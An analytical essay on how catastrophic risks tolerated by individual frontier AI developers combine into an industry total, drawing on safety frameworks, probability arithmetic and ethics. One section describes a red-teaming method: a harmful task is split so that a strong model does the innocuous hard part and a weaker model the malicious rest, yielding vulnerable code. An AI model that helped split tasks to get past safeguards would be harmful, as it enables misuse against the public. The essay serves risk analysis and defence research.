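# Adding up the catastrophic risk that separate frontier AI developers each accept

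## How a single developer decides what risk is acceptable

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and some researchers fear that later ones could escape human control. Most leading developers have published a company policy, called a framework, that sets out how the developer looks for these dangers, which safeguards it will adopt, and when it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Each company writes its own framework and judges its own models by it.

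Suppose each of five developers estimates that its models have a one-in-a-thousand chance (a number invented for illustration) of causing a catastrophe in the coming year, and decides that this risk is acceptable. Each developer has met its own standard, but the public bears the risk from all five at once. Nobody has set a limit on that total, and nobody is responsible for calculating it.

The example flatters real developers in one respect: it gives them a number.

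### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

Engineers and regulators use "risk" to mean the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A risk tolerance is the level of risk, stated in both of those terms, that an actor commits not to exceed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls this a risk threshold. It suggests that a threshold for AI might be that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

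Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. "Per flight-hour" and "per plant-year" are units of account, which specify what a limit applies to and the period it covers. The unit matters as much as the figure, because a limit of one in 10,000 for each plant allows much more total risk than the same limit for all the country's plants combined.

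Many industries use two figures of this kind. When risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that further cuts would cost grossly more than they are worth. The principle goes back to a British statute of 1974, and critics have long complained that it is vague. It also governs how much effort an operator must make, so two plants can both satisfy it and still carry quite different risks.

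AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold is a predefined model ability for which the developer's framework requires further safeguards, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical weapon. Several frameworks arrange these safeguards into named tiers, or safety levels. Capability thresholds are practical because a developer can test what a model can do, whereas estimates of the resulting harm are still highly unreliable, according to Koessler and colleagues. But the harm also depends on how many malicious people can access the model, how determined they are, and how well society has prepared.

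The two kinds of limit ought to connect, and Koessler and colleagues describe how:

1. Somebody states a risk tolerance.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which traces the paths from a model's abilities to actual harm.
3. They use it to find the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerance if nobody added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.
4. They choose safeguards that would bring the estimate back under the tolerance.

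Under this scheme, developers use the capability threshold for day-to-day decisions, and the risk tolerance explains why the threshold is set where it is. The paper dates from 2024, when only three companies had published frameworks with capability thresholds. According to the paper, these companies mostly considered whether a model *could* contribute to a large-scale harm and seldom how likely that was. They had begun the second step, building risk models, without having taken the first.

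Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies state risk tolerances but use them to inform decisions, not settle them. The case against setting tolerances is that a company that must show a number below a limit has a reason to produce low numbers, and any choice of limit involves awkward trade-offs between harms and benefits. Koessler and colleagues want tolerances stated partly because a company that decides what is acceptable after seeing its results will be tempted to accept those results. Another of their reasons is that a tolerance can use the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars of damage, for a cyber risk and a biological one. This matters for totals because capability thresholds such as "expert-level hacking" and "undergraduate-level weapons help" have no common unit and can't be added.

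### What companies promised at Seoul

Much of the frameworks' present form comes from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies there committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks from "a model or system" would, without adequate mitigation, "be deemed intolerable". As Koessler and colleagues quote the commitment, a company could define its thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, or the setting in which people use the model. A company could therefore keep its commitment without ever stating a probability. The governments at the summit declared that they intended to identify thresholds at which the risk from frontier AI would be severe without mitigation.

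The companies' promise applies to each model or system separately. They did not promise to limit the combined risk from all of one company's models, or from all companies.

Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six others that had made the commitment, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not yet done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitment nor published a framework. Any total based on published frameworks would leave out these eight developers.

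### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher initially scored how companies identify, analyse and treat risk, and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed everything for consistency. They scored each criterion from 0 to 100%, where 10% meant a bare acknowledgement and 50% a moderate treatment with important gaps.

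The team read only the frameworks and took them at face value, so a company that does more in private than it promises in public would score too low. They scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which ranked third of the twelve. These are reasons not to rely on the ranking, but they matter less for the findings on risk tolerance, which mostly concern whether a statement exists at all.

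Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost every other company scored below 10%.

Most companies did describe in words the harm they meant to avoid. What they wrote, in the versions that SaferAI assessed before February 2026, varies a good deal:

| Developer | Harm the framework described |
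|---|---|
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage through scaled-up fraud |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |

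No company in the study gave a probability for the harm it described and committed to keeping risk below the product of the two. OpenAI's definition earned 10% on this criterion, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such an event the company would accept. NVIDIA multiplied likelihood by severity and by "observability", and Cohere graded the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, but neither company used its scale to set a maximum acceptable risk.

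Any widely used model has some chance, however small, of contributing to a hundred deaths, so a refusal to accept such an outcome, read literally, would forbid every release. Since the companies do release models, each must be accepting some probability of that outcome, and readers have to guess it from the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a developer without an explicit tolerance sets one implicitly through its choice of mitigations, where outsiders can hardly examine it. An explicit figure would also help outsiders notice if a company later relaxed its standard.

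The developers also set different thresholds for severity. OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars is at least a hundred times xAI's floor of $1 billion. Even if both companies published a probability, the two figures would refer to different events. xAI did not state a tolerance for loss of control over its models, and Google DeepMind expressly declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

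None of the twelve companies documented how it had arrived at its standards. Nearly all scored zero on seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to relevant research and to information from industry forums.

SaferAI's demanding benchmark calls for a risk tolerance for each domain, perhaps measured in dollars for cyberattacks and in deaths for biological weapons. A developer could fully meet that criterion without ever stating how much risk it would accept across all domains combined.

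### Anthropic's move from a ceiling to a balance

Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic has changed its own the most visibly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version that SaferAI scored, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". That promise relied on safety levels. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the original 2023 policy paired levels of capability with the mitigations needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The company called those mitigations AI Safety Levels, so it defined the risk as acceptable once it reached the required level.

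Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and had amended it four times by the summer. In Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, AI Safety Levels describe only the safeguards around existing models. For more capable models, the company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument for safety. For simpler chemical and biological weapons, the developer should argue that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. The policy does not quantify "significantly" or set any numerical risk tolerance.

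What it does contain is a procedure. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the risk that remains after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. (The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case rests heavily on comparison with competitors.)

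A company that weighs risk against expected benefit can accept more risk as it comes to expect more benefit, and it estimates both itself, whereas a ceiling on risk, however vague, would eventually require it to stop as risk rose. If several developers each do this weighing separately, nothing in the procedure keeps the sum of their risks below any particular level. Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. One reason it gives for rewriting its policy is that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers, while its earlier policy aimed at an acceptable level for its own models regardless of what the others did.

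Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, and they include an overall assessment, so at least one developer has committed to considering its models together. Anthropic (2026) introduced them as reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". But the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words rather than numbers. The report describes expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and one dangerous kind of hidden misalignment as "very unlikely". The policy sets how often a report must appear but not the period over which to count the risk, even though calling something "very unlikely" this quarter is a different claim from calling it "very unlikely" this decade.

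Events in November 2026 showed how much a capability threshold can differ from a judgement of risk. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that automates AI research, which it counts as met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate. In the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about the company's trajectory.

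A few days before, METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So the number of thresholds crossed would be a poor guide to how much risk a developer is running.

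### Whose standard the law enforces

Legislators have begun to build on the frameworks, but they still let companies decide what risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates the standards it set for itself.

The European Union specifies more of what a framework must address. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and it places duties on the provider, the company that supplies the model. Measures against the risk must take account of its severity and probability. Providers can show compliance by signing the EU Code of Practice, under which, according to Stelling and colleagues, they give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. The law thus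 classifies models and assigns responsibility one provider at a time, not across the market as a whole. The Act's rules for high-risk AI systems use the term "overall residual risk", but it refers to the combined hazards of one such system, not the combined risk from competing suppliers.

Koessler and colleagues thought regulators were the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, and at least one chief executive, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, now wants to give them a veto. He set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess their risks before training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, and regulators could block training or release if they deemed the risks unacceptable. This would take the final decision away from the developer,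 but the regulator would still need a standard for "unacceptable" and would have to decide whether to judge each model alone or together with the models already in use.

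## How separate risks combine into a total

A regulator that judges models together needs a way to combine their risks. Even if every developer supplied a probability, the regulator would still have to choose among several totals that people easily confuse.

Suppose two developers each have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. If the two risks are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 75%. It is less than 100%, the sum of the two probabilities, because both developers might get through the year safely. The sum is the expected number of catastrophes. If the year could be repeated many times, there would be one catastrophe per year on average, with two in some years and none in others.

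Expected harm also depends on severity. It is the sum, over all possible catastrophes, of each one's probability multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose ten developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an accident that kills a thousand people, and an eleventh has the same chance of causing one that kills a million. Expected deaths are then 1,010 a year, and the eleventh developer accounts for 99% of them. A count of expected catastrophes would give all eleven equal weight.

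Expected harm reduces risk to a single score. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that such a score can hide uncertainty and create false precision, particularly when people use it to compare different kinds of risk. Engineers who study chemical plants keep small and large accidents apart by adding together F-N curves, which plot the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people.

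### When a plain sum is close enough

Two risks are independent if learning that one catastrophe had happened would not change the probability of the other. A developer with probability pᵢ of causing a catastrophe has probability 1 − pᵢ of not causing one. Multiplying these second figures for all developers gives the chance that the year passes without a catastrophe. For independent risks, then:

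P(at least one) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The symbol ∏ means "multiply together".

The plain sum is always a little higher than the combined risk, because it counts twice the cases in which two developers both cause a catastrophe. This overlap is tiny when the risks are small. If two developers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, both would do so in only one year in a million.

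If the risks are not independent, the formula fails, but a weaker result called Boole's inequality still holds:

P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The probability of at least one catastrophe is at least as high as the largest individual risk and no higher than the sum of the individual risks, however those risks are related. A regulator who knew only each developer's true probability of causing a catastrophe could therefore place the total between these two figures.

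### Twelve developers or 48 releases

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve developers. None of those companies stated a probability, so this illustration assumes that each accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe per year. Those risks add up to 1.2% per year. If they are independent, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 1.19% per year. Over ten years, the sum is 12% and the exact figure is 11.3%.

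If each developer applies the same tolerance to every release and makes four releases a year, there are 48 chances of a catastrophe each year instead of twelve. The table compares these cases with a single limit for the whole industry and with a limit that applies to each release again in every year it remains in use.

| What the 1-in-1,000 tolerance covers | One year: sum | One year: at least one | Ten years: sum | Ten years: at least one |
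|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole industry, per year | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Each developer, per year | 1.2% | 1.19% | 12% | 11.3% |
| Each release, once | 4.8% | 4.7% | 48% | 38% |
| Each release, for every year in use | 4.8% | 4.7% | 264% | 93% |

For a single year, the choice of unit of account affects the total much more than replacing the sum with the exact formula, which barely changes it. Counting risk per release instead of per developer makes the total about four times as large, and counting it per developer instead of for the whole industry makes it about twelve times as large.

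The bottom row shows the case where nobody withdraws any model and a model's risk does not fall as it ages. By the tenth year, people are using 480 models. If the world carries on much as before after each catastrophe, the sum of 264% is an expected number of 2.64 catastrophes. It can't be a probability because it exceeds 100%. The row is too pessimistic for hosted models, because developers do retire them. It fits open-weight models better, since a developer can't recall a model's trained parameters after publishing them.

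Units can also make a limit look stricter than it is. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) restates the US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours as one per 114,155 plane-years. A hypothetical fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at all times would accumulate that many plane-years in a little over eleven years, so it could average one catastrophic failure in that time and still meet the limit.

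The same work defines a risk tolerance as the *aggregate* level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems, and notes that in aviation a regulator sets the figure. Because AI has no such regulator, it recommends that developers set and document tolerances themselves for now, in consultation with the public. But if society would accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year from all AI systems combined, and each of the twelve developers adopts that figure as its own tolerance, the total risk could be nearly twelve times what society agreed to.

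### One cause behind many failures

The exact figures in the table assume that developers' failures are independent, which is hard to believe of companies that use similar technology. David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter *The Real AI*, compares the risks to linked coin tosses, where if the first coin lands heads, the rest will too. The analogy fits risks that come from uncertainty about whether a shared technique is safe.

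Suppose that each of the twelve developers has a 1-in-1,000 risk that comes entirely from one flaw in a training method they all use. In a given year, either all twelve models fail or none does. The probability of at least one catastrophe is then 0.1%, a twelfth of the sum. If half of each developer's risk comes from a shared flaw and half from causes of its own, the probability is about 0.65%.

The same complication arises when adding risk across years. Summing to 12% over ten years treats each year's risk as independent. Some risks are like that, such as the chance that a capable terrorist group forms in a given year. But if the 0.1% reflects doubt about whether a method is safe at all, and an unsafe method would cause disaster in its first year, then the next nine years add almost no risk.

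Shared causes reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe but don't change the expected number. In the example with one common flaw, the average is still 0.012 catastrophes per year, but all twelve happen together, in one year out of a thousand. Twelve catastrophes at once could do more than twelve times the damage of one, because hospitals, emergency services and governments would have to respond to all of them at the same time. An industry could therefore meet a limit on the probability of at least one catastrophe more easily by having every developer rely on the same method, even though the harm could be greater. A limit on expected harm would avoid this problem if the estimates of harm included the extra damage.

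There is not yet an agreed way to estimate these connections for AI. Ziosi and colleagues list two related open problems: how to build risk models that capture interdependencies, and how to measure risk in a way that reflects how it accumulates across the field.

### A catastrophe that can happen only once

Some of the harms that worry AI researchers, above all human extinction, can happen only once. The expected number of such catastrophes therefore equals the probability that one happens, and can't exceed one. Each developer's estimate, made as if no other developer existed, leaves out the possibility that another developer causes the catastrophe first. Adding these estimates therefore counts some catastrophes that an earlier one would have made impossible.

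With twelve developers at 1 in 1,000, this error is the familiar difference between 1.2% and 1.19%. With large risks it takes over the calculation, as an online exchange between Krueger and a reader illustrates. Krueger had suggested that, with three to ten frontier developers, the risk added by one of them should "naively" be between a third and a tenth of the total. The reader answered with a deliberately simplified example about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people:

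1. Three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone.
2. The fate of the world depends on whichever developer gets there first.
3. There is a 10% chance that this developer's system is aligned well enough not to kill everyone, in which case it also prevents dangerous systems from appearing later.

The chance that at least one developer succeeds in building such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Success leads to disaster nine times out of ten, so the overall chance of disaster is 89.28%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.88 percentage points, far below a third of the total.

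On the same assumptions, a single developer working alone would create a 72% chance of disaster. Adding three such figures gives 216%. The formula for independent risks gives 97.8%, which is still too high because it assumes three separate chances of disaster, while the reader's example has only one decisive event. If that event turns out well, it protects everyone from the developers who come later.

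The example also raises a problem of responsibility. If each developer answers only for the 2.88 points that its own presence adds, the three together answer for 8.64 points of the 89-point risk, which leaves more than 80 points for which nobody is responsible.

Krueger agreed that his analysis had been too simple and replied that it becomes more accurate when the risk is smaller. He was right about this. If each developer had a 1% chance of building the dangerous system instead of 80%, the third would add 0.88 percentage points, almost the same as the 0.9 points it would add if it worked alone. Both also saw that the calculation holds the developers' behaviour fixed, although an extra competitor might make the others take more risk or make an agreement harder to keep. All the numbers in the exchange are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that a well-aligned system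 would stop every later danger. Without that protection, the chance of disaster rises towards the figure for independent risks.

### Misusers who can choose between models

A plain sum can also greatly overstate the risk of misuse. Suppose a single group wants to carry out an attack, needs a capable model to do it, and would have a 0.1% chance of succeeding this year with any one of the twelve developers' models. Each developer correctly reports a 0.1% risk for its own model. The sum is 1.2%, but the true total is 0.1%, because the models are substitutes and all twelve developers have counted the same attack by the same group.

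Having more models to choose from gives a group intent on misuse more chances. Suppose that such a group exists with probability 1%, and that each model's safeguards have a 10% chance of failing against it. Any one model alone then produces the same risk of 1 in 1,000. If the safeguards fail independently and the group tries all twelve models, the risk is 1% × (1 − 0.9¹²), or about 0.72%, which is about seven times the risk from one model rather than twelve. Withdrawing one model would reduce the total by only about 0.03 percentage points, so each of the twelve developers could truthfully claim that its own model made little difference.

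In both examples the sum is at least as large as the combined risk, as Boole's inequality requires. But the inequality applies to probabilities in the world where all the models exist together, and a developer that tests its model alone estimates a different probability. A regulator therefore cannot assume that the sum of the developers' estimates is a ceiling on the true risk.

Suppose that neither of two models can help anyone cause a catastrophe alone, but that a misuser with access to both has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding. Two accurate assessments, each made without the other model, would put the risk at zero, so their sum would also be zero. When both models are available, each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of contributing to a catastrophe. These probabilities add up to 2 in 1,000, which is above the true total of 1 in 1,000. Boole's inequality therefore holds only for the probabilities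 with both models available, which neither assessment estimated.

### Combining models that are safe alone

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested whether such combinations work in practice. They noted that many harmful tasks contain a hard part that looks innocent and an easy part that is plainly malicious. A strong model with good safeguards will help with the hard part, and a weaker model that refuses less will do the easy part, so the user never has to defeat the strong model's safeguards.

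In their main experiment, the researchers tried to get models to produce working software with a deliberately planted security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, making 300 tasks. They paired each of three models from Anthropic's Claude 3 family with each of five weaker models whose parameters are public. They also tested every model alone, both with a single request and with the task divided into parts, which separates the effect of combining two models from the effect of dividing the task.

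The largest gain came from pairing Claude 3 Opus with Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta. The pair succeeded on 43% of the tasks, while Llama alone succeeded on at most about 3% and Opus alone on none. Adding the two individual success rates would have understated the pair's rate by a factor of about thirteen. The gain was smaller for another of the weaker models, which succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks alone and about half with Opus. Jones and colleagues also found gains from combining models to produce explicit images, hacking scripts and messages meant to manipulate simulated social-media users. For the hacking scripts, the best rate rose from 11% to 22%. Success rates generally increased as either the strong or the weak model improved.

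The experiment has limits. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models under test, wrote the programming problems, and OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not under test, judged the answers because expert judges would have cost too much. Getting past the strong models' safeguards directly might have worked better for some tasks, but the researchers did not try very hard to do this. None of these harms is a catastrophe. The results show that a pair of models can be much more dangerous than either one alone, but they can't be used to estimate how much such pairs add to the risk of a biological attack, for example.

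Later work suggests that the problem persisted beyond the models of 2024. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* that dividing up harmful tasks still worked on newer models, although tracking a user's requests over time showed promise as a defence. *Magnet* (2026) reports that spreading a task across separate sessions raised success rates for some models and made no meaningful difference for others.

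A developer can track only the requests it receives. If a user takes one part of the task to a competitor, or runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer sees only an innocent question. Its risk assessment and the competitor's may each be accurate about their own model, yet neither may include the risk from using the two together. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers reassess a model throughout its life, since every new model creates new combinations with the old ones. A developer's estimate can therefore go out of date even if its own model hasn't changed.

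*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that, through combinations like these, a family of models might exceed a threshold for catastrophic risk even if each model is below it. Its main example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that "wouldn't have occurred without it". Both parts of this definition are hard to apply to multiple models. When a misuser combines two models, it is hard to say that either one directly caused the harm. When either model would have been enough on its own, removing just one would not have prevented the harm, so neither meets the definition. Kasirzadeh suggests simulating how models interact but warns against relying on such a simulator as the only safeguard.

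### Why approved risks tend to be underestimates

The examples so far have mostly assumed that developers estimate their own risks correctly, but real estimates contain errors. A developer that overestimates its risk is likely to hold its model back, while one that underestimates it by the same amount is likely to go ahead. Released models therefore come disproportionately from developers whose estimates were too low.

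In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed a closely related problem, in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everybody, such as publishing dangerous information. Every member wants only what is best for everyone, and each acts if the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who imported a few rabbits to Australia in 1859 in the belief that they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same, and only one person had to be optimistic enough to do it.

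Their model gives the action a true value V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each person estimates this value with a random error, and is equally likely to guess too high or too low. Let p be the probability that one person mistakes a harmful action for a beneficial one. If N people make independent errors, the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The same formula gives the probability of at least one catastrophe when the risks are independent.

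When the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one person has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. Extending the calculation to twelve gives 87%. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The most favourable estimate decides the outcome, and that estimate tends to be more favourable in larger groups. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, introduces the idea through its parallel in auctions, where the winning bidder may well have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

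The model fits some AI decisions directly. If any of several developers could be the first to publish an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, the most optimistic developer decides for all of them, and can't reverse the decision. Ordinary releases are a little different, since each developer decides about its own model. Here the selection affects the total in another way. Suppose that twelve developers each have a model with a true risk of 2 in 1,000, and that each is equally likely to estimate it at 1, 2 or 3 in 1,000. The estimates are right on average. If every developer releases its model only when the estimate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, about four of the twelve will do so. Their reported risks add up to 0.4%, but the true sum is 0.8%. (The numbers are again invented.)

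So even an honest regulator who added up honest estimates would tend to get a total that was too low. A careful developer can allow for this. Bostrom and colleagues propose that each person should ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has judged it harmful, and then require a more favourable estimate before going ahead. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should act whenever the estimated value is above zero, but a member of a group of four should act only if the estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The adjustment requires some idea of how many others face the same choice. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest sharing information, voting, or deferring to an institution with authority to decide.

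The main objection is that mavericks and whistleblowers have historically done a great deal of good by acting when their peers disapproved. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of deferring to the group might not have improved matters in the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent action that encouraging it did them good. This is a serious objection to telling developers that they should defer to one another, since holding back a useful model has downsides too. It is a much weaker objection to correcting the arithmetic, because the risks of approved models will still tend to be higher than their developers estimated, whether or not bold decisions turn out well on balance.

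The right correction depends partly on whether developers make the same mistakes. In the model, if all twelve used the same flawed test, the chance that at least one would wrongly go ahead would fall from 87% to 16%. But whenever one developer made that mistake, all twelve would.

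## The argument that acceptable parts can make an unacceptable whole

Arithmetic can show how large a total risk is, but it can't show that the total is too large. That takes a claim about how much risk society should put up with. The worry about developers who each choose their own risk tolerance is easier to test as an argument in steps. It is a reconstruction, from points that philosophers and AI researchers have mostly made separately:

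1. There is some level of total catastrophic risk that society should not exceed in a given period.
2. Each frontier developer sets its own risk tolerance without regard to the risk that the others impose.
3. These risks fall on the same people, and they roughly add.
4. The resulting total is higher than the level society should not exceed.
5. So society bears too much risk, even if every developer stays within its own tolerance.

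The claim that society should have a limit on catastrophic risk is a moral one. A survey could measure how much risk people would accept, but not how much they ought to accept.

The claim about how developers set their risk tolerances mostly holds, as anyone can check by reading their frameworks. Anthropic's policy does refer to competitors, but it uses them for comparison and does not set a limit on the total risk across developers.

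Shared flaws, interchangeable models and dangerous combinations can each move the total risk well away from the sum of the developers' separate risks, so judging whether the risks roughly add requires technical evidence about all three. The argument also rests on a small moral assumption that a person's exposure to risk matters regardless of how many companies it comes from.

The claim that the total risk is already too high has the least support. It requires a numerical limit and an estimate of the total, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored provide neither.

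Without that claim, the argument still supports a weaker conclusion, that nothing in the present arrangement keeps the total risk below the right limit, whatever that limit is. Someone who thinks today's models are nearly harmless can accept this.

### How much risk people say they would accept

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares Sam Altman, the OpenAI chief executive who was then about to release GPT-5, to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in an opening bridge. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two of the passenger's closest relatives.

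Häggström points out several differences between the two cases. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new model will cause a catastrophe. GPT-5 might do far more good than five saved minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake instead of four. Unlike Altman, the driver asks his passengers. Häggström thinks each of these differences gives Altman more reason for restraint. That seems right about the asking, but an unknown probability could also be far below 1%, and the analogy gives us no way to know.

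Häggström doesn't think the limit on acceptable risk can be zero. He would not object to GPT-5 if it had a 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of ending civilisation, since crossing a street probably carries a greater chance of setting off a global catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he considers a great many for a single product. He takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous harms.

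In a 2023 blog post that Häggström discusses, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept for the sake of continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Häggström declines to name a figure, saying only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He grants that others can contest this estimate, but he thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model.

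Aaronson's 2% covers AI development as a whole, and Häggström warns against applying it to each release. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen releases, he writes, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction passes 50% at the 35th release, or at the 693rd if the risk per release is one in a thousand.

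One person's figure doesn't show how much risk the public would accept, and neither do the polls Häggström cites. They suggest a "silent majority", at least in the West, for slowing the race towards superintelligence, but wanting to slow down is compatible with almost any numerical limit. Forecasts don't reveal a limit either, because they only estimate the danger. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of a disastrous outcome at 10 to 25% in 2023, but Amodei could consistently think that a much smaller risk would be too high. To find a limit, a survey would have to tell people what period the limit covered, whether it applied to one release or to all of them, and what benefits they could expect in return.

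### Whether more benefits justify a higher limit

More developers bring more benefits as well as more risk. If one developer's products are worth a 1-in-1,000 risk, it seems arbitrary to refuse a second developer that offers equally valuable products at the same risk. On this view, the limit on total risk should rise with the number of developers, much as a country that doubles its air traffic might accept twice as many crashes.

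This is a reasonable position for accidents that a society can survive. After an air crash, investigators look for the cause, insurers pay compensation, and later flights become safer. Over many flights, benefits and losses come close to their averages, and a regulator who finds the losses too high can tighten the rules.

None of this works for a catastrophe that ends civilisation, because no investigators would be left and the benefits from every developer would be lost, not only those from the one that caused it. A defender of the higher limit can fairly answer that, for a single year and small probabilities, an expected-value calculation already includes extinction as a very large harm. Over a longer period, however, a limit that grows with the number of developers makes extinction, which is irreversible, much more likely. Suppose that each developer may run an independent 1-in-1,000 risk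 of extinction every year. Humanity then has a 90% chance of surviving a century with one developer, but only a 30% chance with twelve.

The assumption that each additional developer brings as much benefit as the first is also doubtful. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first developer's products are worth 100 units to society and the twelfth's add 2, because people can already get nearly the same service from the other eleven. If the twelfth developer adds as much risk as the first, society takes that risk for a fiftieth of the benefit.

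This reply has limits too. A new developer may lower prices, prevent one company from becoming too powerful, or draw customers away from a more dangerous rival. The overlap between similar models can reduce the added risk of misuse as well as the added benefit. The reply is stronger for accidents inside a company while it trains or tests a model, because the twelfth developer can cause one even if nobody needs its product.

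So the objection from benefits means that the right limit depends on what society gets in return for the risk, but a limit is still needed. A developer that compares its own risks with its own benefits has not made that comparison for the whole industry.

### Small chances and Parfit's fishermen

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a group of fishermen who share a large lake. Each can catch more if he doesn't restrict himself, and this barely affects any of the others. The fishermen believe they can ignore such trivial effects, so none of them does anything he considers wrong. After a few seasons the catch collapses, and they can't feed their children.

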